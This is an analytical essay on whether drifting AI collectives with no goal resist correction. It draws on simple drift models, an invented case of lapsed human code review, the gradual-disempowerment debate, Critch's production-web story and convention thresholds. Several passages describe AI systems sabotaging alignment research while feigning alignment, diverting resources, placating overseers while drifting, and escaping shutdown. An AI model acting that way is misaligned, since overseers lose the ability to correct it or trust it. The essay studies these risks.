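# Whether Collective Drift Without a Goal Resists Correction

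## What it means for a collective without a goal to drift and to resist correction

AI systems increasingly work with one another. For example, one may write code and another review it, while people and firms supply the instructions and live with the results. A *collective* is a set of many AI systems, often together with the people and firms that use them, whose interactions produce joint results. A collective can drift away from what people want even if no member intends this and the collective itself has no goal. How serious the drift is depends on whether people can undo it. Sceptics expect that they can, because nothing in such a collective would resist correction. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the slow loss of human influence to AI, raises the possibility that people could respond to such problems as they emerge.

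### Members, overseers and goals

A *member* of a collective is a person, firm or AI system that takes part in it and can change only its own conduct. An *overseer* is a person or body, such as a developer or a regulator, that is outside the collective's daily work and has authority to change or stop it. A company can be both an overseer of the agents it runs and a member of the wider market where those agents interact with other firms' agents. Its authority over its own agents doesn't extend to the market as a whole.

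*Drift* is a cumulative change in a collective's behaviour that nobody chose as a whole, though people may have chosen every step. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a progressive decline in the behaviour, decisions and mutual coherence of AI agents over long interactions. Rath counts three kinds of decline: outputs depart from the intent of the task, agents stop coordinating well, or agents adopt strategies that nobody planned. Drift in the wider sense need not involve a decline in skill, because a collective can get steadily better at something that people no longer want.

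*Correction* means bringing the collective back to acceptable behaviour and keeping it there. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. What counts as acceptable behaviour likewise depends on who is judging it, so anyone who claims that a collective is hard to correct has to say who is overseeing it.

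A *goal-less* collective has no goal of its own, whatever goals its members have. Chin and colleagues count a group as an entity capable of control if it has some way of deciding on goals together, and they allow such an entity to contain smaller ones with their own goals. A company with a board meets this criterion. Several hundred companies whose agents exchange code do not, because they have no procedure for choosing a goal together, even though each company and its staff have plans.

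*Deliberate resistance* is action an agent takes to prevent correction. *Structural resistance* is difficulty of correction that arises from how the collective's parts interact, without any agent in it aiming to prevent correction. A collective without a goal can show either kind, since a member who likes the present state may defend it for private reasons. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

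### An invented example: the lapsed sign-off

Suppose several hundred software firms build on the same shared code. AI agents at each firm write changes, and agents at other firms review them. At the outset, all the firms agreed that a human engineer must read and approve every change before it takes effect.

In the first months the engineers read the code. But the agents' reviews are good, the queue is long, and the engineers rarely find any problems, so they begin to read only the summaries. One firm gives small changes a standing approval, and another raises the limit for what counts as small. After two years a script fills in the sign-off field, and hardly any human has read the code that everyone runs.

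Nobody decided to abolish human review, and the rule requiring it never changed. The engineers wanted to clear a queue, the firms wanted to ship, and the agents' operators had set them to get working changes accepted. The overseer might be a regulator or a foundation that maintains the shared code. It wants a lasting correction, in which engineers start reading the changes again and keep doing so.

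Parts of this invented story have real counterparts. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a large site for shared code, has more than doubled since late 2025. New users of Claude Code approve all its actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers the same research, adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. People who approve fewer steps may therefore have shifted their attention rather than withdrawn it, as the people in the invented story have done.

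### A model of drift with and without a pull

Let x(t) be the distance between the collective's behaviour and the intended behaviour in period t. In the sign-off case, 0 stands for as much human reading as the rule intended, 10 for almost none, and a negative number for more than anyone asked for. A simple model of the movement is

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(m − x(t)) + noise

Here m is the resting point, and a (between 0 and 1) is the share of the gap between the present state and m that closes each period. The noise represents chance events, which are equally likely to move the collective in either direction.

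With a = 0, the middle term vanishes and the collective wanders. Its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of time, so noise of about 1 unit per period moves it about 5 units in 25 periods, in either direction. If an overseer pushes it from 10 back to 0, it stays there until noise moves it again, and it is as likely to move away from 10 as towards it. In the essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint gives the physical example of a satellite, which has no tendency to return to its old orbit after someone slightly alters its path. A collective like this is easy to oversee because the overseer only needs to check it occasionally and push it again if necessary.

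Now let a = 0.2 and m = 10, and suppose that the overseer again pushes the collective back to 0. Leaving the noise aside, a fifth of the remaining gap closes in each period. The collective stands at 2 after one period, then at 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9, and at about 6.7 after five. The general formula is

x(t) = m + (1 − a)^t × (x(0) − m)

and it follows that half of any gap disappears in roughly three periods, however large the gap was. Extra force therefore buys little. An overseer who pushes twice as far, to −10, delays the whole return by only those three periods.

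To hold the collective at 0, the overseer has to push by a × m, or 2 units, every period for as long as a and m keep their values. A steady push of 1 unit leaves the collective at 5. When the overseer stops pushing, the collective starts to return to 10. The overseer can instead work on the causes, by weakening the pull or moving the resting point.

A pull is a problem when a is positive and m is far from where people want it. But when m = 0, the same equation describes a collective that recovers from its own accidents without help.

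Chains of language models show something much like m and a. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 successive model calls. Every call in a chain had the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They used six models and 20 starting texts, ran five chains for each combination, and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. They related the last text of each chain to the first to estimate the position towards which each property moved and the strength of that attraction, from 0 to 1. They found such a position for every combination of model, task and property. The attraction was strongest for toxicity, which fell quickly to nearly zero, although the tasks did not ask for politer texts. Open-ended instructions produced a stronger attraction than the instruction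 to rephrase.

The strength in that experiment covers a whole chain, whereas a is the pull per step. Under the model above, a pull of only 0.045 per step adds up to a strength of 0.9 over 50 steps, so someone who checked a single exchange could easily miss that pull. The experiment is limited because its main runs used copies of one model in a straight line, and the change was in the style of a text, not the conduct of firms. In the toxicity result, the resting point was also where most people would want it.

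Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted nearly the same equation to conversations in which one model gradually drifts from its instructions. They measured how far the model's word-by-word predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that was given the original goal. The divergence levelled off. In simulated customer conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, though in some cases drift resumed in later turns.

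That pattern is what one would expect if the push left the pull in place, but the estimates are shaky. Dongre and colleagues put the resting level of one small model at 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them, but a larger model's rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Their evidence for a restoring force is that high divergence in one turn tends to precede a fall in the next, with fitted slopes close to −1 or steeper. However, values that scatter independently around a fixed average also give a slope of −1, without any restoring force. The results support a stable level of drift better than they support a pull towards it, and each concerns a single model in a short conversation.

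There is even less evidence for groups of agents. Rath simulated 847 workflows and found that drift resumes after an intervention unless someone keeps managing its causes, such as the irrelevant material that accumulates in the agents' working memory. The workflows ran no real agents, so this finding follows from Rath's assumptions. The simulated drift also sped up over time. The equation above cannot reproduce this if m is fixed, because its pull weakens as the gap closes, but it could if the resting point m itself moved away.

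### Why a pull needs no goal

Followers of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, would object to the phrase "goal-less collective that resists correction". They have held that a system is goal-directed if it tends to maintain or regain some state despite disturbances. By that definition, any collective with a positive a has a goal.

Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a system can return to a state after a disturbance without having a goal. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any moderate knock, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. A damped pendulum behaves the same way. Defenders of the cybernetic view have added conditions to exclude such cases, but Bedau uses a pendulum as a counterexample to several of them. For instance, if two independent forces must restore the state, a pendulum with a steel bob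 above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both draw the bob back. Bedau does consider the system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 percent goal-directed, but returning to a state does not by itself distinguish that system from the marble.

Someone who still prefers the cybernetic definition can call the collective goal-directed. The equation stays the same, and so does the overseer's problem.

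A goal can help a system withstand more kinds of interference. Flint compares a ball alone in a valley with one accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier is placed across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. This partly supports the sceptics, because a system that resists only through its structure can't devise a response to a new measure, so an overseer who finds the right barrier can expect it to hold. But even without the robot, a ball pushed uphill rolls back down.

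Unlike with the marble, the parts of a social process can change while the pull remains. Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out which steps. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant, a walker who gets distracted soon rejoins the others, and the group still arrives if the people at the front and back swap places. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away. Critch attributes the robustness of such processes to a control loop, a feedback that counters deviations, and suggests looking for loops that no single agent contains. In his account, treating the process as an agent would confuse more than it helps.

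The walkers share a destination, so they are an imperfect analogy for a collective that has none. In the sign-off case, no firm aimed for the state they all reached. Yet an engineer at one of these firms who goes back to reading every change will soon face a queue of impatient colleagues, and so will any replacement who does the same.

The absence of a goal thus leaves the value of *a* undetermined. It is not yet settled which real processes pull a collective towards the drifted state. Candidates include competition, selection among behaviours, the increasing difficulty of reversal, people who benefit from things as they are, and conventions that members can leave only once a critical mass moves together. Where none of these operates, *a* is close to 0 and the sceptics are right.

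### Three measures of resistance

Three things describe the degree of resistance: how much must change at once, what must be spent or given up to make the change, and whether the correction lasts.

How much must change at once depends on the shape of the pull. In the equation above, the pull grows with distance and never ends, so no single push is large enough. Real pulls usually have an edge. Flint notes that every basin of attraction has a rim, and a ball carried past it rolls somewhere else. In the sign-off case, the question is whether one firm can restore human reading and stick to it, or whether forty firms, or all of them, have to do so in the same month.

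Correction takes engineers' hours, delays every change, and may put the member that goes first at a disadvantage to the others. Who bears this burden matters more than its total. A burden that a regulator could spread across an entire industry may be too much for one firm acting alone.

Duration is how long behaviour stays acceptable after the overseer stops pushing. Suppose people can tolerate any distance up to 5. In the worked case, a push back to 0 then keeps behaviour acceptable for about three periods. With a = 0 and noise of 1 unit per period, the same push lasts about 25 periods on average. An overseer with enough money can make up for a short duration by repeating the push, but must then keep paying indefinitely.

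A collective is *effectively uncorrectable* when a correction exists in principle but requires more resources or coordination than those concerned can or will supply. Too many members may have to change together, the correction may take more resources than those who have them will commit, or it may lapse so quickly that someone would have to keep renewing it indefinitely and nobody will. Whether a collective is effectively uncorrectable depends on who is overseeing it and when. For example, if a regulator can require every firm to have its engineers read changes again, and can afford to keep checking, the lapsed sign-off is correctable, though expensive to fix. It may still be effectively uncorrectable for a single firm acting alone.

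All of this assumes the overseer knows there is something to correct. Chin and colleagues break the control loop into sensing, deciding and intervening. In the sign-off case, the overseer could fail at the sensing stage, because the records look the same whether a script filled in the field or an engineer did so after an hour's reading.

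## The argument that drift is harmless because nothing opposes correction

The sceptical argument rests on a contrast. An AI system that sought power would have reason to hide its progress and to defend itself against anyone who tried to stop it. A drifting collective without a goal has no such reason. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Correction fails chiefly when something opposes it.
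2. Only something with an aim can oppose a correction.
3. A goal-less collective has no aim.
4. Gradual change leaves people time to notice it.
5. AI systems can help with the repair.

The sceptic concludes that people can correct such drift at low cost once they see it, so the danger is mild.

Premises 2 and 3 establish only that the collective itself won't deliberately resist, so the sceptic also has to assume that any members who would defend the drift are few or weak. Premises 4 and 5 address two ways an unopposed correction could still fail: people might learn of the drift too late, or they might not know how to undo it. A correction could also fail because it takes more resources than anyone will commit, and the argument relies on premise 1 alone to rule that out.

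### Slow problems and power-seekers

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives the best statement of the argument, comparing the slow loss of human influence with a takeover by AI systems and a coup by people who use them. It argues that a takeover or coup may become apparent only when it is too late to respond, and that powerful AI systems or people will be pushing to bring it about. A gradual loss of influence gives people a chance to study the problem as it unfolds, when they will understand it far better than anyone can today. They could also use powerful AI to address it, and if everyone stands to lose, they will all have a strong incentive to help.

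Tom infers that work on the problem can wait, which is a weaker claim than that drift is harmless. He agrees that drift will deserve attention while it is happening. He also guesses, in notes he calls very rough, that humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose power with well-aligned AI as it is to suffer an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. (An AI system is *aligned* if it does what the people it works for want.)

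How much AI can help depends on what is wrong with it, so Tom distinguishes mild misalignment from sabotage. A mildly misaligned system asked to do alignment research might care only about getting a good mark for its report. Its work would be poor, but it wouldn't try to stop people from improving their checks, and once it had its mark it wouldn't collude with other systems or hide what it had done. Tom thinks people would probably notice this kind of failure. A saboteur would pretend to be aligned while spoiling the research.

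Tom also doubts that mild misalignment would last, although he allows that it might. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while the drift unfolded. If they were good enough to make some progress, their better-aligned successors would make more. If they were too misaligned to make progress, they might be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

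All of this concerns the honesty and diligence of individual AI systems. In the case of the lapsed sign-off, every agent could be honest. If asked whether a human had read a change, the reviewing agent would say that none had, but the engineers would still have the same queue.

Tom's separate answer to such problems is that few people would need to agree. He counts a handful of dominant countries and leading AI companies, run by dozens of people. They would deal with one another many times, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Repetition makes cooperation stable because a player who betrays today can expect punishment tomorrow. Tom expects such a group to coordinate easily if it has truthful AI advisers. His case therefore depends on having few decision-makers as well as no opponent. Several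 hundred software firms would have too many decision-makers unless a regulator could act for all of them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could cost humanity its influence without any abrupt takeover. Its premise is that institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But a state that depends on its citizens' work also has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content, whether or not they vote. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

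Tom accepts part of this. He notes that cultures that made people unproductive used to lose out to others, and that this limit disappears once human labour has no economic value. One participant in the discussion adds that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, but only because they needed them.

The second half of the thesis is that the economy, culture and the state may weaken one another instead of acting as checks. For example, people who have lost their wages have less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer needs them has less reason to protect what they have left. Tom replies that the process never starts, because people would still own capital even if they earned no wages. They could have AI invest it, and governments could tax AI systems' income at more than 50 percent. Because people would hold the money,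 culture would have to please human customers and the state would have to answer to human owners. He concedes that there might be few owners. He also asks why three domains that start in good order shouldn't keep one another in good order. One of the paper's co-authors agrees that the economy and culture are closely linked, but sees no reason why the link should favour people.

A small model shows how each side could be right. In each of the three domains, let the shortfall be the amount by which human influence lies below what people want. Every period, people repair a share r of each shortfall, and each domain adds k times its own shortfall to each of the other two. The total shortfall is then multiplied each period by

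1 − r + 2k

When r = 0.2, the drift shrinks by a tenth each period if k = 0.05 and grows by a tenth if k = 0.15. In both cases, the domains affect one another and nothing opposes the repair. The drift shrinks only if r is larger than 2k, and neither side has estimated these quantities.

Kulveit's reply to Tom gives a reason to expect r to fall as the drift proceeds. Property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on capital or public payments depend on the state more than workers do. Tom objects that everyone already depends on it completely. A further reply, written on Kulveit's behalf, is that someone who loses their savings can still live on wages, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If that is right, people lose the means to recover from drift as it proceeds.

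Kulveit also doubts that the people formally in charge could act. The British customs service descends from bodies that collected duties for the king in about the thirteenth century, when he had a large say in setting them and could spend the revenue. The service still collects in the monarch's name, but the monarch decides very little. AI systems inside a ministry or company might likewise serve the organisation rather than the person at its head. Tom asks why that person wouldn't foresee this and adjust the systems' goals.

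### Whether people who notice will act

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings also went from having absolute power to being figureheads.

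The kings are a poor example of drift without an opponent. As a participant in the discussion of Tom's essay points out, Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Louis XVI was also executed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers with these cases in mind. The landowners fit better, since new industries could overtake them without attacking them. But their case is a failed correction only if they tried to stop the change and couldn't, and Duvenaud's remark gives no evidence of that.

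Tom himself describes a scenario in which people have plenty of time to act but don't. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they divert part of the proceeds to worthless ends of their own. Even so, anyone who hands more decisions to AI gains an advantage over their rivals.

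People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI systems are entitled to their own projects, and others that nothing 20 years away matters. People prefer assistants that play down the danger, so companies stop selling ones that speak frankly about it. A minority sees what is going on, but everyone else takes its warnings as an attack. The hundreds of leaders who could intervene distrust one another. Agreements between countries fail because the countries can't verify each other's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another's before trusting it, and the other country refuses in case the inspector passes on its secrets. By the end, more than 99 percent of what the AI systems produce goes to purposes of no value to people.

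Tom finds this story coherent and more convincing than he expected, but he still doubts it. He says cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One of the paper's co-authors answers that old people usually lose their influence well before they die. Tom also expects that AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, that this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and that employees of AI companies will want truthful systems for their own use. He finds it hard to believe that people wouldn't try hard to coordinate if the drift threatened to kill everyone.

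The story undermines both premise 4 and premise 5. Having time to notice a problem does little for people who would rather not know, and an AI assistant can't help to repair something that its user refuses to discuss. The discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* includes a dispute about a similar point. One participant holds that the current technical plans are necessary but insufficient, because even if they succeeded, nobody would know what to do next. Another participant disagrees, appealing to corrigibility, the property of an agent that allows people to stop or change it. Corrigible systems would remove one obstacle, but they would carry on as before until somebody asked them to change.

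Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind portray people as far too passive. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues alongside a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both, he argues, every feedback reinforces the danger, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. That assumption amounts to setting r near zero in the model above without giving a reason.

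Jedlička has historical grounds to object. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a strike by American screenwriters who demanded protective rules. Jedlička says the workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, and so may be better able to organise than earlier generations were. He expects different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

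This supports premise 4, since people might respond to a change before it has fully arrived. It also counts against the sceptic's argument, because Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise in its defence, and they would then oppose a correction. A revolt also isn't necessarily a correction. By Jedlička's own account, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that some harms become visible only once they are deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and the climate, and that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before any unrest interrupted it. His paper gives good reason to think that r is above zero, but it doesn't specify under what conditions the opposition would win.

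### The production web

Critch made the opposite case in more detail with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021). In the story, software can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, since they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Together with new factories that can make almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years these firms have replaced nearly all their staff, who leave with generous pensions.

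People receive many cheap goods. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators can't trace their transactions. Courts judge a dominant company largely by whether its customers suffer, so nobody can make a legal case against firms whose prices keep falling. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely placate it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. Eventually it uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

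Critch varies the details to show that they matter little. In a second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the web's firms, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch sees competition as the feedback that leads every version to the same outcome.

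#### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the story blames the wrong thing. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then give the shareholders the proceeds. Competition may explain why firms produce and save so much, but it doesn't determine what people do with the output. If drinking water ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it for their owners as to secure electricity for their factories.

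Christiano also asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't tell its board where things were heading. Even if no firm was getting what it wanted, each would have reason to tell its people and ask for their help.

Critch answered that by then the boards would have given up such meetings. At first the automated executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects its course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch suggests this is partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

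He thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against treating a number close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. His example is 0.9999 raised to the power of a million, which is practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of what people value and the losses multiplied, almost nothing would remain after a million decisions. But about 90 percent would remain after a thousand, so if a board met the executive every thousand decisions and restored what had been lost, the loss would never exceed about a tenth.

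Christiano thinks an executive that needs such meetings is already badly misaligned. He compares it to someone who takes another person's belongings and doesn't return them when asked, so the owner can prevent this only by checking every day. He considers an executive that keeps its board content at every step, while moving ever further from what the board really wants, a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Both he and Critch would fix the executive, but Critch would also seek an agreement among the boards that made it safe to slow down.

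Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano might have different cases in mind. Critch's description fits if a small team can fix the system in a couple of days, since the system was then only slightly misaligned to begin with. Christiano's fits if fixing it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it.

#### How large the pressure is

Christiano also thinks the pressure is too weak to matter. Suppose everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and one person saves only 95 percent, spending the rest on living well. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. Taxes typically move far more than that from high savers to low savers. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take a very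 small part of such an economy.

Critch agrees that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worries about the early years. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares only about efficient business arises inside one of them. Its gains are too small at any moment to alarm the leaders on either side, but they add up. The first culture pulls ahead, and the second lets a similar group grow in order to keep up. Christiano asked where the group's initial advantage came from if the others could also invest for the future. Critch replied that the others would often find it easiest to copy the group or invest in it. Christiano accepted that this would strengthen the group once it was ahead, but still saw no reason why it would get ahead.

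A third participant argued that a few governments could impose a slowdown. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. These powers have regulated companies for much less important reasons than human survival, and they could give up some efficiency and still stay ahead of everyone else. They could lose this lead if AI allowed small firms or countries to match them. Critch remained unconvinced. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3 percent.

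#### What each of them concedes

Critch conceded that his story describes a failure to bargain and that he should have said so more plainly. He was willing to call the firms in it misaligned, and he agreed that better alignment techniques would make the boards' choice less tempting. Christiano conceded that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He also accepted that commercial incentives might not produce safe systems, because customers would be reasonably happy with an executive that only appeared to do well.

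Christiano and Critch still disagree about how much sacrifice correction would require. Christiano expects preserving human values to require very little unless individual AI systems prove hard to align. Critch expects coordination to require a lot even if they don't. A hypothetical story and rough arithmetic can't settle this disagreement.

The production web also comes to resist correction. By the end its facilities are well defended, and in the third version a government that wanted to shut it down would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The earlier stage is more relevant to the sceptic's argument, because any board could still bring the meetings back, no machine would prevent it, and every board would be glad if all of them did.

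### Whether a missing opponent makes correction cheap

The argument therefore assumes that if nothing opposes correction, correction requires little effort or sacrifice. But people can have enough time, full knowledge and capable AI helpers and still decline to make the sacrifices it requires. An opponent makes correction harder, because people have to overcome it and it may respond to whatever they try. Without one, people still have to do the work of correction and accept any losses, including those to whoever moves first.

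Tom comes close to this point in the discussion of his essay, where he says he is confused about why people could never coordinate to rein things back in if the AI systems weren't seeking power. One of the paper's co-authors suggests that coordination could fail because, even when everyone would gain from an agreement, there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains, so the parties may go on arguing over their shares.

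A real case would count against the premise if it met four conditions: the people with authority over the collective knew about the drift, they wanted to reverse it, they had the technical means, and nobody acted to stop them. If the correction still failed, lapsed or demanded more than they were willing to give, then it was hard even without an opponent. The last two conditions are easy to overlook. If the people in charge lacked the technical means, the sceptic can blame a lack of tools, which better AI might supply. The sceptic can also blame a hidden opponent unless the case rules one out, such as a company that lobbied against a new rule while praising it in public.

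One such case would refute the claim that unopposed drift is always easy to correct. But premise 1 is only that correction *chiefly* fails when something opposes it, so testing it requires comparing opposed and unopposed corrections of similar-sized drift, by how much effort each took and how long it lasted. If the unopposed corrections typically took a tenth of the effort, the sceptic would be largely right, even if a few of them had failed. If they took about as much effort as the opposed ones, premise 1 would be false.

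Researchers could run a version of this comparison with AI agents. They would let a group drift without instructing any of the agents to protect the group's habits, then restore the original behaviour in one agent, a quarter of them or all of them at once. In a second set of runs, they would add an agent with orders to obstruct the correction. The difference in effort between the two sets would measure what an opponent adds, and the effort needed in the first set would measure structural resistance. If resetting the agents one at a time worked and the group stayed corrected, the sceptic's premise would hold for that group.

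The lapsed sign-off would allow a similar test outside the laboratory. Suppose a regulator orders engineers to read every change again, no firm objects, and inspectors confirm for a year that the engineers comply. The inspectors then stop coming. If engineers are still reading the code a year later, the correction lasted without further inspection. If a script is filling in the field again, the correction lapsed even though nobody opposed it.

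## Shared conventions that members cannot leave one at a time

A correction can fail to last even when nobody opposes it, if each member's best choice depends on what the others are doing. A *convention* is a pattern that each member follows because the others follow it. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the example of a crowded pavement, where it hardly matters whether people keep left or right as long as they all do the same. Conventions can differ between neighbouring groups. In the Netherlands, Protestants wear their wedding rings on the right hand and Catholics on the left, though either hand would do.

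Whether engineers read code could also become a matter of convention. Suppose the firms in the sign-off example combine their changes into a joint release every evening. Nobody can read a day's changes in time, so a firm whose engineers insist on reading them misses the release, and its software stops working with everyone else's. If all the firms read the changes, they would release once a week and every firm would be ready. Each firm keeps to the daily release only because the others do.

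### A threshold of three in seven

Suppose the firms deal with one another in pairs. Two firms that both follow the drifted practice earn 3 each, two that both follow the better practice earn 4 each, and two that differ earn nothing. If a share p of the other firms follows the better practice, a firm can expect 4p from following it too and 3(1 − p) from staying where it is. It gains by switching only if

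4p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 3/7

So about 43 in 100 firms must move together, although every firm would be better off once all of them had moved. A firm that moves alone earns 0 instead of 3. If ten move, each earns about 0.4 while those that stayed earn about 2.7, so the ten would earn more by going back. Once 43 have moved, the next firm earns slightly more by following them. Each further move increases the gain from moving for the rest, until all hundred have moved and earn 4 each.

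Unlike the equation for drift in the first section, which always led back to the same resting point, this one has two, with a threshold between them at 3/7. If an overseer moves 40 firms to the better practice and then stops watching, all of them will return to the old one, but if the overseer moves 45, the rest will follow on their own. The better practice then sustains itself just as the drifted one did. A convention therefore strongly resists small corrections, but a large enough correction does not need to be renewed.

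Switching all the firms need not take many resources. At the threshold, each firm earns about 1.7, so the hundred firms together lose about 130 for each period they spend there. After the switch, they gain 100 per period. An overseer might spend nothing if it promised to cover the losses of any firm that switches before enough others do. If the firms believe the promise, they all switch and none has losses to claim. But the overseer needs enough money to make the promise believable, and it has to know which firms have really switched, which the sign-off records don't show.

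Making the better practice more valuable lowers the threshold more slowly than one might expect. If matching on the drifted practice is worth A and matching on the better one is worth B, the threshold is A/(A + B). With A at 3 and B at 30, the better practice is worth ten times as much, but about 9 percent of the firms would still have to move together.

### Counting the mistakes needed to leave

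In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young modeled how a population might leave a convention by accident. Its members know some of what others have done recently and choose the best reply to it, but occasionally they make mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) explains that Young assumed every combination of mistakes has some chance of happening, so no convention lasts forever. Young calls the number of mistakes needed to move from one convention to another the "resistance" of that move, which is one measure of structural resistance.

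Suppose each member independently makes a mistake in a tenth of all periods. With the payoffs above, a group of ten leaves the drifted convention when at least four members make mistakes at once, which happens in about one period in 80. A group of a hundred needs at least 43 simultaneous mistakes, and the chance of that in any one period is about one in a hundred million billion. A small team can therefore reasonably wait for an accident to end the convention, but this is hopeless for an industry.

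Young also showed that as mistakes become very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in only some of its conventions, which he called stochastically stable. With the payoffs above, the better convention is the stable one, because leaving it takes 57 mistakes in a group of a hundred. But a small change in the payoffs reverses this. Suppose a member who keeps to the drifted practice still earns 2 when it meets one that has moved. The threshold then rises to 3/5, so leaving the drifted convention takes 60 mistakes and returning to it takes only 40. In the long run the population mostly follows the drifted convention, even though everyone would earn more under the other. This variant may fit the sign-off case better than the original, because a firm that approves changes with a script may do tolerably well whatever the others do.

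*Coalitional stochastic stability* objects that such results can be unrealistic when members act as a coalition. Forty-three firms in the same trade association can agree on a date to leave the convention, which takes one joint decision instead of 43 separate ones that happen to coincide. Young's count therefore measures how hard it is to leave when members can't make binding agreements with one another. When they can, the difficulty is in reaching an agreement.

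### Thresholds among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a committed minority has to be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then sent in confederates who always typed the same alternative name.

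When confederates made up 21 percent of a group or less, they failed to change the convention, and on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In groups with 25 to 27 percent confederates, between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted the new name, and a group with 31 percent reached full agreement. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

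All names paid the same, so the formula above gives a threshold of one half. Memory explains part of the gap. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted, people choose the name that would have worked best in about their last twelve encounters. If a quarter of the people someone meets use the new name, there is about a 1 in 70 chance that at least seven of the last twelve did. The person then switches, at least for a while, which makes such runs more likely for everyone else. If only 15 percent use it, the chance is about 1 in 1,500, and someone who switches usually meets enough users of the old name to switch back.

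Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 percent threshold to be universal. Their players had no attachment to a made-up name for a stranger's face, whereas people often care about the practices they follow. When the researchers' model included a bias towards the established name, the threshold rose only a little. They also cite observers who put the threshold for women in corporate leadership at 30 to 40 percent.

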